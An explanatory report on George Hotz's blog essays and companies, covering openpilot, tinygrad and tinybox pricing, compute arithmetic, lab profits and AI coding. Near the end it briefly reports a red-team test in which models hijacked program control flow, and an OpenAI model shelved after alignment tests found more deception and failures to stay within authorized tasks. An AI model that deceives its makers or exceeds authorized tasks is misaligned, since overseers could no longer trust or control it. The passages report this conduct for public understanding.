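# George Hotz's blog essays on AI, computing and society

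## Hotz, his blog and his step back from comma.ai in 2022

George Hotz, born in 1989, is an American programmer and entrepreneur who became known as a hacker under the name geohot. In August 2007, aged seventeen, he became the first person on record to remove the lock that tied the original iPhone to one phone network. In January 2010 he broke into the memory of Sony's PlayStation 3, and a year later he published a secret key Sony used to keep pirated games off the console. Sony sued, and they settled in April 2011 on the condition that Hotz never hack a Sony product again. He then worked briefly at Facebook, Google's security team Project Zero and the AI start-up Vicarious. He has since founded comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance device for ordinary cars, and the tiny corp, which sells AI computers.

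Hotz began working on AI full time in 2015, according to a speaker biography from USENIX, a computing association. The biography describes AI as "the last problem humanity will ever have to solve". Hotz estimated at the time that people had about 19 years left on the planet, or until about 2034.

Hotz started comma.ai in September 2015. His prototype was an Acura ILX that steered itself along a California interstate, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Engadget's *Riding shotgun in a DIY self-driving car* (2016) reports that he said at a press event in Las Vegas the following May that there was "a big leap" from a hack that one person builds in a basement to a product that many people can buy and a team can maintain.

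Comma.ai's first product, the comma one, was to be an add-on kit for cars that people already owned, but it never shipped. In October 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration urged Hotz to delay sales and asked how the device worked and how he had tested its safety. Electrek reported that he had until November 10 to reply or face penalties of up to $21,000 a day. He cancelled the comma one on October 28, in a message from Shenzhen, and about a month later released the driving software, openpilot, for anyone to copy and change.

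openpilot keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, holds it in the centre of its lane, and warns of collisions and of drifting out of the lane; Software Engineering Daily's *Special Episode with George Hotz* (2022) lists these four functions. The driver still has to watch the road, and a camera in comma's device checks that the driver does. On the car industry's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5, this is Level 2. At Level 5 a car needs no human attention at all.

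### The blog and its vocabulary

Hotz's blog, at geohot.github.io, is titled "the singularity is nearer". The title plays on *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence and merge with it. Kurzweil's sequel has the same title as the blog.

The posts are informal and provocative, but they can also be technical. For example, *the tiny corp raised 5M* (geohot, 2023) announces funding for Hotz's second company. It begins "Here we go again" and includes a few lines of working code, a complaint about crashing graphics drivers, a job advertisement and many insults. Hotz wrote that about ten companies had designed their own AI chips, and that raising the capital "just involves convincing foolish investors". He then asked those companies why they were so arrogant as to think they could beat a chip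 already on sale. The post also gives prices, transistor counts and memory speeds, so readers can check much of the argument.

Hotz's blog covers much more than his companies. *Five Years of Tinygrad*, from December 2025, is a progress report on a software project. Two essays on broader subjects followed a month later. *Will I ever own a zettaflop?* (2026) is about how much computing power one person might come to possess. In *How do I stop participating?* (2026), Hotz argued that the future depends heavily on who owns the robots. He used "owns" in the hacker's sense of having root, the level of access that lets someone change anything on a machine. By that definition, legal title to a robot would mean little if someone else could reprogram it remotely.

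The posts repeatedly refer to *compute*, the processing power used to make and run AI models. It is usually measured in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second. A petaflop (PFLOPS) is 10^15 operations per second, an exaflop 10^18 and a zettaflop 10^21. The $999 graphics card that Hotz praised in the 2023 post has a theoretical peak of 123 trillion operations per second, so about eight of them make a petaflop.

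*Training* produces a model from data. The computer runs the model on examples, measures its errors and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce them. *Inference* is running the finished model, as openpilot does each time it turns a camera image into a path for the car. Training a large model takes vastly more compute than answering one question with it. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A *frontier lab* is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies mostly sell access to models that stay on machines they own or rent. Hotz wants people to have "an AI that they own, both training and inference", which would cost much more than downloading a model and buying a computer able to run it.

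### The letter of October 2022

On the last weekend of October 2022, Hotz posted a letter on GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts his blog, announcing that he would take time away from comma.ai. This report relies on passages quoted in Tesla North's *Comma AI's George Hotz 'Taking Time Away' from the Self-Driving Company* (2022) and Teslarati's *Comma AI founder George Hotz is stepping down from the company*, neither of which reprinted the whole letter. The passages make his reasons clear enough, but they don't show the order in which he argued them.

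Hotz stepped back mainly because of the kind of work the company now needed. In a line quoted by Tesla North, he hoped that some people get joy from "actually doing the thing and not just solving the problem", and that those people were at comma. Getting a neural network to steer a car is solving a problem in this sense, while doing the thing includes building thousands of reliable devices, supporting new car models and answering customers. He made the same point in a passage quoted by Teslarati: "It's no longer a race car. It's a boat." Boats need planning and patience, and he claimed to have little of either. If comma succeeded, the credit would belong to the people there who could steer one. He described his own role as "a cheerleader and court jester".

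Hotz thought comma could become a consumer electronics company with more than $100 million in revenue without raising money again, but he did not think he was capable of running such a company. Its device then started at $1,999, so $100 million in revenue would mean about 50,000 sales, presumably in a year. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, estimated that a couple of thousand people had installed openpilot devices. That estimate is loose and may well be too low, but even if the true number was several times higher, comma would have needed manufacturing and sales operations on a scale it had never had.

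The press accounts add two other motives, on weaker evidence. Teslarati reported that Hotz had tired of running a company that was short of revenue and always needed cash. SemiWiki agreed about the investors and added that Hotz could not get a particular Qualcomm chip and alleged that Qualcomm was blocking him on purpose. Both motives are plausible in a year of chip shortages. But neither appears in the passages that the two Tesla sites quoted, and the remark about not needing to raise money again is hard to reconcile with the first.

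Another passage in the resignation letter anticipates Hotz's later essays. He called his current struggle "psychosocial" rather than technological. The "technology of sovereignty", he wrote, was only part of the battle, particularly if it was invented after "non invasive wireheading". Wireheading is the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, so that a person feels satisfied without doing anything. Hotz seems to have feared that machines for keeping people content would arrive before machines that make them independent.

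By 2022, openpilot had a good reputation and a small following. In November 2020, Consumer Reports had ranked it above every other driver-assistance system it tested, including Tesla's Autopilot. Other firms were building on its code, including Merlin Mobility, which adapts it for drivers with disabilities. SemiWiki wrote that users had yet to report a single unhappy experience, which is hard to believe. The lack of publicized crashes among a few thousand cars is also weak evidence of safety. Hotz judged that comma could now survive without him, which he wrote had not been true the last two times he tried to step back.

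### A long exit

Hotz gave up day-to-day leadership of comma.ai but kept a seat on the board, so headlines suggesting he had left were premature. Within a week he had founded the tiny corp, which the letter had described as "a hobby" with fewer than three people and under 1,000 lines of code. In late November he began a twelve-week internship at Twitter, but he left before Christmas because he had decided he could make no real impact there. Software Engineering Daily introduced him that December as both president of comma and a Twitter intern.

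Hotz kept the title of president for years, along with some of the work. In February 2024 he discussed running comma on The Jim Rutt Show, in *EP 221 George Hotz on Open-Source Driving Assistance* (2024). In January 2025, Wccftech reported that he had tried version 13 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, called it "really good" and said comma "should be there in 2 years". He added that comma was "massively scaling up" its training compute and buying Nvidia hardware because nobody there wanted to deal with AMD's. As president, he was still setting targets, recruiting and discussing purchases. *Comma AI's Survival and Future*, lzwjava's AI-generated summary of his talk at the company's 2025 conference, describes him as president and "Chief Cheerleader", close to the role he had chosen for himself in the letter.

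Hotz left comma.ai entirely in November 2025, according to the encyclopedia biography *George Hotz*, which cites only his LinkedIn profile for the date and gives no reason for his departure. The two-year target for matching Tesla ends in January 2027, so others will have to meet it.

### What he took from comma.ai

Hotz came to believe in hardware only later. When he released openpilot in 2016, he told the journalist Kirsten Korosec (2016) that business models had "a lot more to do with ownership of networks than hardware sales". Such a network gains value with each new user and is hard for rivals to copy. By his first interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, if the automated summary by Summify is right, he had concluded that self-driving cars have no such advantage. Passengers do not care how many other people use the same brand of self-driving system, so he expected competitors to *commoditize*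 the technology, making it so widely available that its price falls towards its cost. He still considered other ways to earn money, such as car insurance.

Comma settled on a simpler business model, which was selling a hardware device. Introducing the second interview in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz*, Fridman gave the price of the comma two as $1,000. Two years later, the starting price for comma's hardware was about double that. The 2023 funding post describes the same model for the tiny corp: "We sell computers for more than they cost to make." Many technology companies of the period instead sold below cost, hoping to own a market later.

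The software stayed free. "Download our stuff, build it into your cars, don't give me anything," Hotz says in Reason's *This Hacker Is Making a Driverless Car in His Garage*. Principle is hard to separate from convenience here, because the release came directly after the regulator's letter, and SemiWiki thought it was meant to avoid NHTSA's sanctions. It also had a commercial cost, since anyone could sell a device that ran openpilot, and kits were on sale on the Chinese shopping site AliExpress by 2022. comma therefore had to make its profit by building a device that people preferred to the copies. Hotz nevertheless let anyone use and modify the software of his second company, the tiny corp. Fridman had described comma as the Android to Tesla's iOS, Android being the phone system that Google lets other manufacturers use. In 2023 Hotz reused the comparison, casting Nvidia as Apple and the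 tiny corp as Android.

His contempt for well-funded rivals also dates from the car years. In a 2016 talk covered by Robohub, a robotics news site, he judged self-driving companies by their "shippability" and said only Tesla passed. He was harshest on Cruise, which had begun with an add-on kit much like his own and then, he said, sold out. According to Summify, he later doubted that Waymo's capital-heavy approach could be profitable. His view of these rivals has proved partly right. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI days before Hotz's letter, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, while comma, with far less money, survived both. But Waymo, the best-funded of them, has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, which openpilot cannot do.

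He was more accurate about timing. In December 2020 Elon Musk was confident that Tesla would reach Level 5 within a year, and comma publicly offered him a $10,000 bet against it. "We think you'll win, but not that fast," the company wrote. Tesla missed the date. Hotz has since been similarly skeptical about timelines for coding agents, AI systems that write and change software over many steps, and compares the excitement about them to that about self-driving cars.

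## The tiny corp posts: cheap computers that people own

On 24 May 2023 Hotz announced that the tiny corp, which was to follow comma.ai's business model, had raised $5.1 million. He wrote in the funding post that the company's goal is "to commoditize the petaflop".

Hotz starts his case for that goal with an estimate that the human brain does about 20 PFLOPS. At the time, a computer that fast cost about $1 million to buy or $100 an hour to rent, more than most people could afford. He argued that as AI became more useful, a few large organizations might come to control most of the world's compute.

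At Hotz's own prices, buying makes financial sense only for heavy users. A million dollars pays for 10,000 hours of rental, or about fourteen months of continuous use. A company that trains models day and night should buy the machine, but someone who needs it for an hour a day could rent for 27 years with the same money. For most individuals, then, the reason to own is control. Hotz objected to "closed AI running in a cloud you've never seen".

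### Is a brain 20 petaflops?

Nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Based on what neurons and synapses do, he estimated a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not enough to match a brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%.

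Hotz's figure, 2 × 10^16, is in the upper part of that range and twenty times Carlsmith's 10^15, which makes it a cautious estimate for someone who hopes people will soon be able to afford a brain's worth of compute. The range still leaves the price very uncertain. With the $999 card that Hotz recommended, 10^15 operations per second takes nine cards and about $9,000, while 10^17 takes about 813 cards and $812,000. Hotz's post also leaves out Carlsmith's condition that the hardware matches a brain only if it runs the right software, which may be very hard to create.

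### The bet on software

Hotz thought the AI chip start-ups had failed because of their software. Some of their chips worked and offered about as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's. But none of the companies wrote a decent *framework*, the software that turns a researcher's description of a neural network into instructions for a chip. Most researchers use a framework called PyTorch, which runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. These researchers had no reason to switch to an equally good chip with worse software.

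His alternative relies on the predictability of neural networks. An ordinary program makes choices as it runs, so its next instruction or memory access can't be determined far ahead. Chip designers therefore add caches, which keep recently used data close by, and branch predictors, which guess what the program will do next. Neural networks seldom need this extra circuitry. Multiplying two tables of numbers takes the same steps whatever the numbers are, so a compiler can plan every calculation and memory access in advance. Hotz claimed that this was true of 95% of the models in use, including language models.

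Hotz thinks CUDA wastes this advantage. Programmers write its kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, in a language that can express any computation. No compiler can predict in general what such a program will do, so the chip again has to make predictions as the program runs.

tinygrad has too small a vocabulary for that to happen. In 2023 it had 12 basic operations. A program could ask for item 3 of a list but not for item *y*, where *y* is a number it has yet to work out.

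Hotz's example multiplies two tables, each with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. tinygrad first relabels the axes, without moving any data, so that every row of one table lines up with every column of the other. It then multiplies the matching items and adds up the products. Storing all 8.6 billion products would take about 34 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the card Hotz had in mind holds 24. But tinygrad is lazy, which means it records operations and runs them only when someone requests the result. By then the sum has been recorded too, so tinygrad can fuse it with the multiplication into one kernel that adds each product to a running total without storing it.

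### Why AMD

The card was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, made for gamers. Each card peaks at 123 TFLOPS, so 20 PFLOPS takes 163 cards, or about $163,000, a sixth of the $1 million price. That excludes the computers to hold the cards, the network between them and the power supply, and it assumes the cards run at peak speed. Hotz wrote that AMD's compiler reached only half the peak on a test contrived to show it off, and that real programs usually reach about a quarter. At a quarter, the same work takes 650 cards and $650,000, although Nvidia's chips also fall short of their peaks.

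Almost nobody in machine learning used the card, because AMD's software was bad. When Hotz put two in one machine, running a program crashed the whole system about half the time. He had tried three times to build AMD's version of PyTorch, and each time it either crashed or gave wrong answers. He saw this as an opening. A start-up with its own new chip can't tell whether a fault lies in the hardware or the software. But AMD's hardware was known to be good, its instruction set was well documented and its driver was open source. The tiny corp would write everything else itself. Its first target was MLPerf, a competition to train a common set of models as fast as possible, in which AMD had never appeared.

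Hotz had mocked investors who back chip companies on a 3% chance of success, but he ended his own pitch by saying that a 3% chance of dethroning Nvidia would make the tiny corp "very very rich".

### The tinybox

The first product, the tinybox, was to hold six of the AMD cards and cost $15,000. TechPowerUp reported 583 preorders and a $1 million order for parts. But the hardware was less dependable than Hotz had promised. The worst faults were in the firmware, the code that runs inside the card, and rewriting the driver could not fix them. T0@st wrote in *Tiny Corp. Prepping Separate AMD & NVIDIA GPU-based AI Compute Systems* that by March 2024 the company seemed ready to drop AMD altogether.

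A little-known AMD debugging tool led tiny corp to change its mind and sell both kinds of computer. The red one had AMD cards and cost $15,000, and the green one had Nvidia cards and cost $25,000. The $10,000 difference is a fair measure of what working software was worth to buyers. "If you like to tinker and feel pain, buy red," the company advised in a message quoted by TechPowerUp.

Sales opened in August 2024 with 13 machines in stock. Wccftech reported peaks of 738 TFLOPS for the red box and 991 for the green one. A brain's worth of compute in red boxes therefore cost about $407,000, two and a half times the price of the bare cards but well under half of Hotz's initial figure of $1 million. A larger model with eight Nvidia cards and 1.36 PFLOPS followed at $40,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI accelerator tinybox pro goes up for preorder for $40,000*.

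The company met at least part of its MLPerf goal. TweakTown's *TinyCorp's new TinyBox AI system* reported that the company hoped to enter both colours of tinybox, and tinyboxes ran tinygrad in the competition's Training 4.0 round, according to tinygrad's *tinybox* documentation. The documentation doesn't give their colour, so it doesn't show whether the company got AMD on the list, as it had aimed to.

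In *Five Years of Tinygrad* (December 2025), Hotz reported six employees, 18,935 lines of code and about $2 million a year from selling computers. The tiny corp now also had a contract with AMD to get AMD's MI350X data-centre chip onto MLPerf by training Llama 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. They had negotiated mostly in public, on Twitter. Hotz wrote that tinygrad beat PyTorch "on many workloads" and probably needed another five years.

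He repeated his case for starting with software, saying that only Google's and Nvidia's chips had "ever been seriously used for training". That was already out of date, since Anthropic was using Amazon's chips to train its models as well as run them. In the Hacker News discussion of *Five Years of Tinygrad*, some readers wanted more progress. One asked what the project had achieved, and another quoted its published target of reproducing a common set of papers twice as fast as PyTorch on one Nvidia card, which requires more than winning on many workloads.

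### Raising money to sell tokens

In March 2026 Hotz set out to raise $20 million from friends and family, at a valuation of $200 million. He planned to buy a building in Oregon with five megawatts of power for $11.5 million and fill it with 3,000 of AMD's next-generation gaming cards, according to TBPN Digest's *Recursive self-improvement is the new AGI* (2026). The company would run AI models there and sell their output by the token (a word or piece of a word) through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. Each month, Hotz expected to earn $600,000 from tokens and $100,000 from renting space to comma.ai, and to spend about $50,000 on electricity.

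On those figures the plan works. The building and the cards, at $2,500 per card, come to $19 million, and $650,000 a month would repay that in about two and a half years, within the three Hotz allowed. His upper projection of $5.4 million a month is much less reliable, because it is nine times the base figure and so appears to need both three times the throughput and three times the machines.

The card price is the weakest assumption. In *This AI Startup Demands AMD to Build a 96 GB RDNA 5*, Zuhair pointed out that AMD had announced no such card, memory was in short supply, and Nvidia's 96 GB card sold for $8,000 to $10,000. Even at $8,000 each, 3,000 cards would cost $24 million, more than the whole round.

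The plan also fits poorly with the founding post, because customers would be renting AI from a building in Oregon that they had never seen. The company boasts in its tinybox documentation, "We don't have a stupid cloud service". Customers would presumably get open-weight models, which they could take elsewhere, so they would be less dependent than in the arrangement Hotz attacked. But he had found that cheap cards might earn more in his own building than in other people's homes.

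### The exabox and the boxes of late 2026

The company's most ambitious product is the exabox, a $10 million computer in a 20-foot shipping container, with AMD or Nvidia chips. The company takes refundable deposits of $100,000 and aims to ship the first ones in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to daily.dev, which summarizes a report by the Linux news site Phoronix. The tiny corp says the machine could complete a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations in ten weeks at half its peak speed, which implies a peak of almost exactly one exaflop.

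| Machine | Price | Peak speed | Price per petaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz's market price, 2023 | $1,000,000 | 20 PFLOPS | $50,000 |
| tinybox red, 2024 | $15,000 | 0.738 PFLOPS | $20,300 |
| tinybox green, 2024 | $25,000 | 0.991 PFLOPS | $25,200 |
| tinybox pro, 2024 | $40,000 | 1.36 PFLOPS | $29,400 |
| exabox, planned for 2027 | $10,000,000 | about 1,000 PFLOPS | $10,000 |

If the exabox ships at that price, and its exaflop is measured in the same 16-bit arithmetic as the tinybox figures, a petaflop will cost a fifth of what it did four years earlier. Buyers would need $10 million to get that price.

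For smaller buyers, 2026 was a mixed year. In October the company released an $11,000 tinybox with four AMD gaming cards. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Tinybox pairs an older 32-core EPYC processor with DDR4 memory* that when critics called it expensive, a spokesperson replied, "We strongly encourage others to compete with us." The reply fits Hotz's wish for 50 competing suppliers, but the critics had a point. Graphics memory determines how large a model a machine can run at full speed, and with 16 gigabytes on each card, the box costs about $172 per gigabyte, against $104 for the 2024 red box.

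Two weeks later, buyers could not order a tinybox with Nvidia cards, and a six-card AMD version had gone up by $3,000 (Amir, 2026, *You can't currently order a Tinybox with Nvidia GPUs*). In November, a $60,000 box with four refurbished AMD data-centre chips sold out in three days, and the price rose by $29,000 (Amir, 2026, *Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM*). People clearly want to own this hardware, but they are competing for a scarce supply.

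The $30,000 Red Kimi, also from November 2026, comes closest to Hotz's original aim. It is meant to sit on a desk and run Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The model takes up about 1.56 terabytes, but the machine's four graphics cards hold only 128 gigabytes, so most of the model has to sit on sixteen solid-state drives.

TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but* examines the company's claim of 40 tokens per second. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a model made of many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token. Each token still needs at least 55 gigabytes of weights, and reading all of them from the drives would allow about four tokens per second. To reach 40, the cards must already hold nearly 90% of the weights each token needs, although they have room for only 8% of the model. The company has not explained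 its method, but this could work if the same experts are used repeatedly or if the company compresses the weights further.

The design also weakens Hotz's 2023 premise that memory access is predictable. The arithmetic inside each expert is still regular, but the choice of expert depends on the text, so nobody can know in advance which weights the machine will fetch.

Still, TechRadar found no cheaper way to keep the full model on one desk. Hotz had wanted people to own "both training and inference". The hardware for inference cost about $30,000 by late 2026, provided a company like Moonshot gave its model away, while the tiny corp's own price for training hardware was $10 million.

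### A zettaflop of one's own

In "Will I ever own a zettaflop?", from 26 January 2026, Hotz imagined owning a zettaflop of compute, a hundred million times as much as a 10-teraflop home computer. In a passage quoted in a Hacker News thread about the essay, he wrote that he could run a million copies of Anthropic's model Claude and "spend a human year in 10 minutes", with "50,000 people working for you, all aligned with you".

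The arithmetic is right. Dividing 10^21 by 20 PFLOPS gives 50,000 brains, and a year has 525,600 minutes, so 50,000 brains would do a person-year of work in ten and a half minutes. With Carlsmith's range instead of Hotz's single figure, the number of brains could be anywhere from 10,000 to 100 million. The ten-minute figure holds only if the work splits into 50,000 separate pieces, as searching a library does. A long proof in which each step depends on the last can't be split this way.

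Power is a bigger obstacle. The tiny corp listed the exabox at one exaflop and 600 kilowatts, so a zettaflop built the same way would draw 600 megawatts, more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Even at the three cents per kilowatt-hour Hotz hoped to pay in Oregon, the electricity would cost about $158 million a year. The thousand exaboxes themselves would cost $10 billion.

Commenters in the thread discussed a zettaflop that costs $30 million and draws 10 megawatts. That would require a 60-fold gain in efficiency and a 333-fold fall in price. If prices keep falling fivefold every four years, as they would have between 2023 and the exabox, a $30 million zettaflop would be available in the early 2040s. Hotz would be in his fifties, so if he has $30 million, the answer to the question in his title could well be yes.

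One reader objected that a million Claudes would not write a better novel than a hundred, or even one, because the model's quality sets the limit. Others replied that many agents working together can take on bigger jobs than one can. Each side is right about a different kind of work. A million attempts are worth much more than one when a computer can check the answer, as with code or a formal proof, because the owner can discard the failures. But somebody still has to read the drafts of a novel. Another commenter similarly wrote "You're the bottleneck not the flops" about Hotz's plan to have the machines read every book.

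The objection also doesn't account for training. A zettaflop machine running at half its peak speed would finish the exabox's ten-week training run in 100 minutes. An owner with the data and the skill could try out new models all day and would not be limited to copies of an old one.

Other readers asked what would happen if everyone wanted a zettaflop. At 10 megawatts each, one calculated, eight billion people would use power equal to about half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the waste heat would warm the planet considerably. Hotz's defenders answered that the machines need not be on Earth. His older and more modest goal of 20 PFLOPS per person would be a huge undertaking, but not physically absurd. At the efficiency those commenters assumed, 20 PFLOPS takes 200 watts, and giving that to everyone would use a little under half of the electricity the world now generates.

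### Who buys the cheap compute?

Cheaper compute does not spread ownership by itself. If the price falls tenfold, a student with $1,000 and a company with $10 billion can each buy ten times as much, and their shares of all compute stay the same. The company's share may even grow if the lower price leads it to spend more. Small buyers catch up only if prices fall faster for them.

Hotz's software could have that effect. Google already avoids paying much of Nvidia's margin, which he put at 80%, by designing its own chips. A student can't do that, but a free framework that makes gaming cards useful for AI would help the student avoid the margin too.

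The tiny corp's sales have so far not changed who controls most compute. At the red tinybox's price, $2 million in annual sales amounts to about 98 PFLOPS, or five times Hotz's estimate for a human brain. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI switched on a single cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips of roughly a petaflop each, about a thousand times as much. Other manufacturers sell far more home hardware than the tiny corp does.

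Hotz's founding post conflates two aims that need to be measured differently. He wants everyone to have their own AI, which depends on how much compute a person can afford. Falling prices help with that even if the largest companies grow faster, and the Red Kimi is real progress. He also fears that large entities will control most compute. Preventing that depends on each party's share of the total, which falling prices don't change. The second aim matters more for his claim in debates that widely held AI protects people against concentrated power. A person with one brain's worth of compute can do a lot without anyone's permission, but would struggle to resist an organization with millions of times as much.

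## Essays on profit, doom, coding and work, 2025 to 2026

Hotz founded the tiny corp to make compute cheap, and he expects AI models to become cheap too. On 19 February 2025 he argued on his blog that the companies building them would not make much profit. He returned to the point on 12 July 2026 in *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (geohot, 2026). He wrote that he was "absolutely giddy" about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents. He thought AI would create a great deal of value, but he objected to the valuations of the frontier labs because "they won't capture it".

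### Value without profit

*Value capture* is the share of a technology's value that its maker keeps as profit. If a coding agent saves a business $1,000 a month and only one company sells a good one, that company can charge almost $1,000. If five companies sell equally good agents, they undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model. If that cost is $50, the business keeps about $950 a month. The agent is as useful as before, but its makers earn almost no profit.

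Open-weight models make this competition hard to escape, because any company with suitable computers can sell access to them without paying for the training. According to Galstian's *Geohot on LLMs* (2026), Hotz sees commoditization by open models as the natural end state. A lab can still charge extra while its model is clearly better than the free ones. But according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, so their makers have little time to earn back the cost of training.

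The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. If prices follow costs, a lab that kept selling the same capability would need about 13 times as many sales each year to keep its revenue level.

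Anthropic's revenue grew anyway, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Customers evidently pay for the newest models even as the old ones become nearly free. This is evidence against the prediction that open models would leave the labs with little to sell.

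Hotz's claim was about profit, though, and the evidence on profit is closer to what he predicted. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, about 3% of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Much of what its customers pay therefore goes to the companies that supply its compute. But Anthropic had made an operating profit the quarter before, and a growing company may choose to spend more than it earns, so one quarter's results aren't enough to settle the argument.

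To justify their valuations, the labs must do much more than break even. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, recalled in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026) that people were talking about a $2 trillion Anthropic in May 2026. That would be about 29 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Marcus doubted that the labs were worth that much, partly because Chinese open-weight models had forced price wars. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, or thirteen years of revenue at the same rate. It can afford that if it keeps growing quickly, but if open models catch up, its prices will fall while its commitments stay the same.

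Hotz thinks this is why labs oppose open-weight models. He argued that the labs fear commoditization and "dress it up" as a concern about safety or China. The labs do have an interest in preventing commoditization, but his company, the tiny corp, benefits from it because it sells computers that run open models.

There is also a security case against some open models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted results from a test by Anthropic's red team, the staff who look for ways to misuse models. The team gave several models 100 tasks in exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, achieved a full control-flow hijack, taking control of which instructions the target program ran next, in 4% of trials. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6%. The earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

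Anthropic gains if people worry about open models, and outsiders can't repeat its test exactly because the benchmark is internal. But they can download GLM-5.3 and try it on other software. A lab can cut off a customer who uses its hosted model for break-ins, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is true even if the lab saying so also wants to protect its prices.

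### Doom as a sales pitch

Hotz published "The Doom Justifies the Valuation" on 21 June 2026. According to readers who quoted and summarized it in a Hacker News thread, copied by the site frontpage, the essay argues that if AI is about to take every job, anyone who wants to avoid permanent poverty needs to own part of a company that makes it. It also argues that predictions of catastrophe make a lab seem far more important than its earnings do. One reader wrote that "the more the public panics, the more investors open their wallets."

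This works only if investors believe the predictions. One commenter asked for evidence that they do, and noted that Hotz describes institutional investors in the post as mostly dismissing mass unemployment. If they dismiss it, fear of it can't be sustaining the price they pay.

Another commenter asked why a company would call its technology dangerous if it wasn't, and pointed to export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model, which were bad for profits. Others answered that these companies depend more on their valuations than on profits, and that alarm about AI could lead to rules against open-weight competitors. A commenter who knows staff at Anthropic and OpenAI replied that every one of them genuinely believes AI could threaten humanity's existence.

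If the staff are sincere, the labs are much less likely to have invented the danger to sell shares. Sincere warnings can still raise a share price, though, and a lab with a grand mission will attract people who already believe in it.

Since June, the labs' fears have also set them back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. These faults are poor advertising, because no business wants an agent that deceives it, even if a cynic could call a model too dangerous to release the best publicity a lab can get. The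 setback was limited, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

That month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Some thought training should stop. Employees who own shares would probably lose money if it did, so share prices are a poor explanation of their fears.

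None of this makes the warnings true. A roofer who earns money by telling people that their roofs leak may be honest and still mistaken, and the way to find out whether a roof leaks is to look at it.

Hotz also had separate reasons for thinking the predictions wrong. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), posted on 11 July, he wrote that he had once expected AI to improve itself suddenly, but stopped believing it after shipping hardware at comma.ai. He argued that a chip takes three months to make and the cheap boat from China takes three weeks, however intelligent the customer is. These arguments address the danger itself, while his theory about valuations explains only why people might repeat a false warning. The theory is therefore of little use to someone who hasn't yet decided that the warning is false.

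By 30 November he was less sure. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), he wrote that recent progress made him "take AI safety more seriously". He feared that one party could gain enough advantage to think it could wipe out everyone else, which he considered unlikely, "but it's not 0". He would support a pause if someone could "magically" arrange one, but he expected a real pause to centralize power. He also thought cyberattacks might disrupt life in 2027 on the scale of COVID. In June, a reader had complained that he was playing down COVID to mock predictions of doom. Hotz changed his mind because of what he had seen the models do, although the labs had the same financial motives as in June.

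### Is a coding model a compiler?

Hotz gave his early view of AI programming tools in *AI coding* (geohot, 2025), from 12 September 2025. He argued that the best way to think of them is as a compiler, a program that translates the code a person writes into instructions for a machine. The prompt is the source code, and the model's output is the compiled version. "You are still doing the coding," he wrote, only in a different language. In his view, someone who wouldn't say that a compiler can code shouldn't say that AI can.

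That language is English, and Hotz thought it a bad choice for three reasons:

- **English is imprecise.** Asking for a login page works because programmers have already written thousands of them. To get something new, he argued, the user has to spell out so much that the prompt becomes as long as the code.
- **English has no specification.** A model can give different programs for the same prompt. Compilers differ from one another too, but each must obey the written rules of its language, and if it doesn't, it has a bug.
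- **Changes are not local.** Altering one part of a prompt can affect the entire output, while a programmer who edits one function can usually leave the rest alone.

Imprecision is the hardest of these to get around, since somebody has to decide what a new program should do. Tests can partly replace the missing specification, because a programmer can use them to define what the program must do in each case and reject any version that fails, however the model produced it. Coding agents also edit existing files, so the programmer can see which lines changed. They run the program, read the errors and try again, whereas a compiler reports an error and stops. The compiler comparison fits a tool that turns one prompt into one program much better than an agent.

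Hotz expected AI to replace programming jobs "in the same way compilers replaced programming jobs". The comparison makes the prediction milder, because compilers ended most writing of machine code by hand, but the number of programmers then grew for decades.

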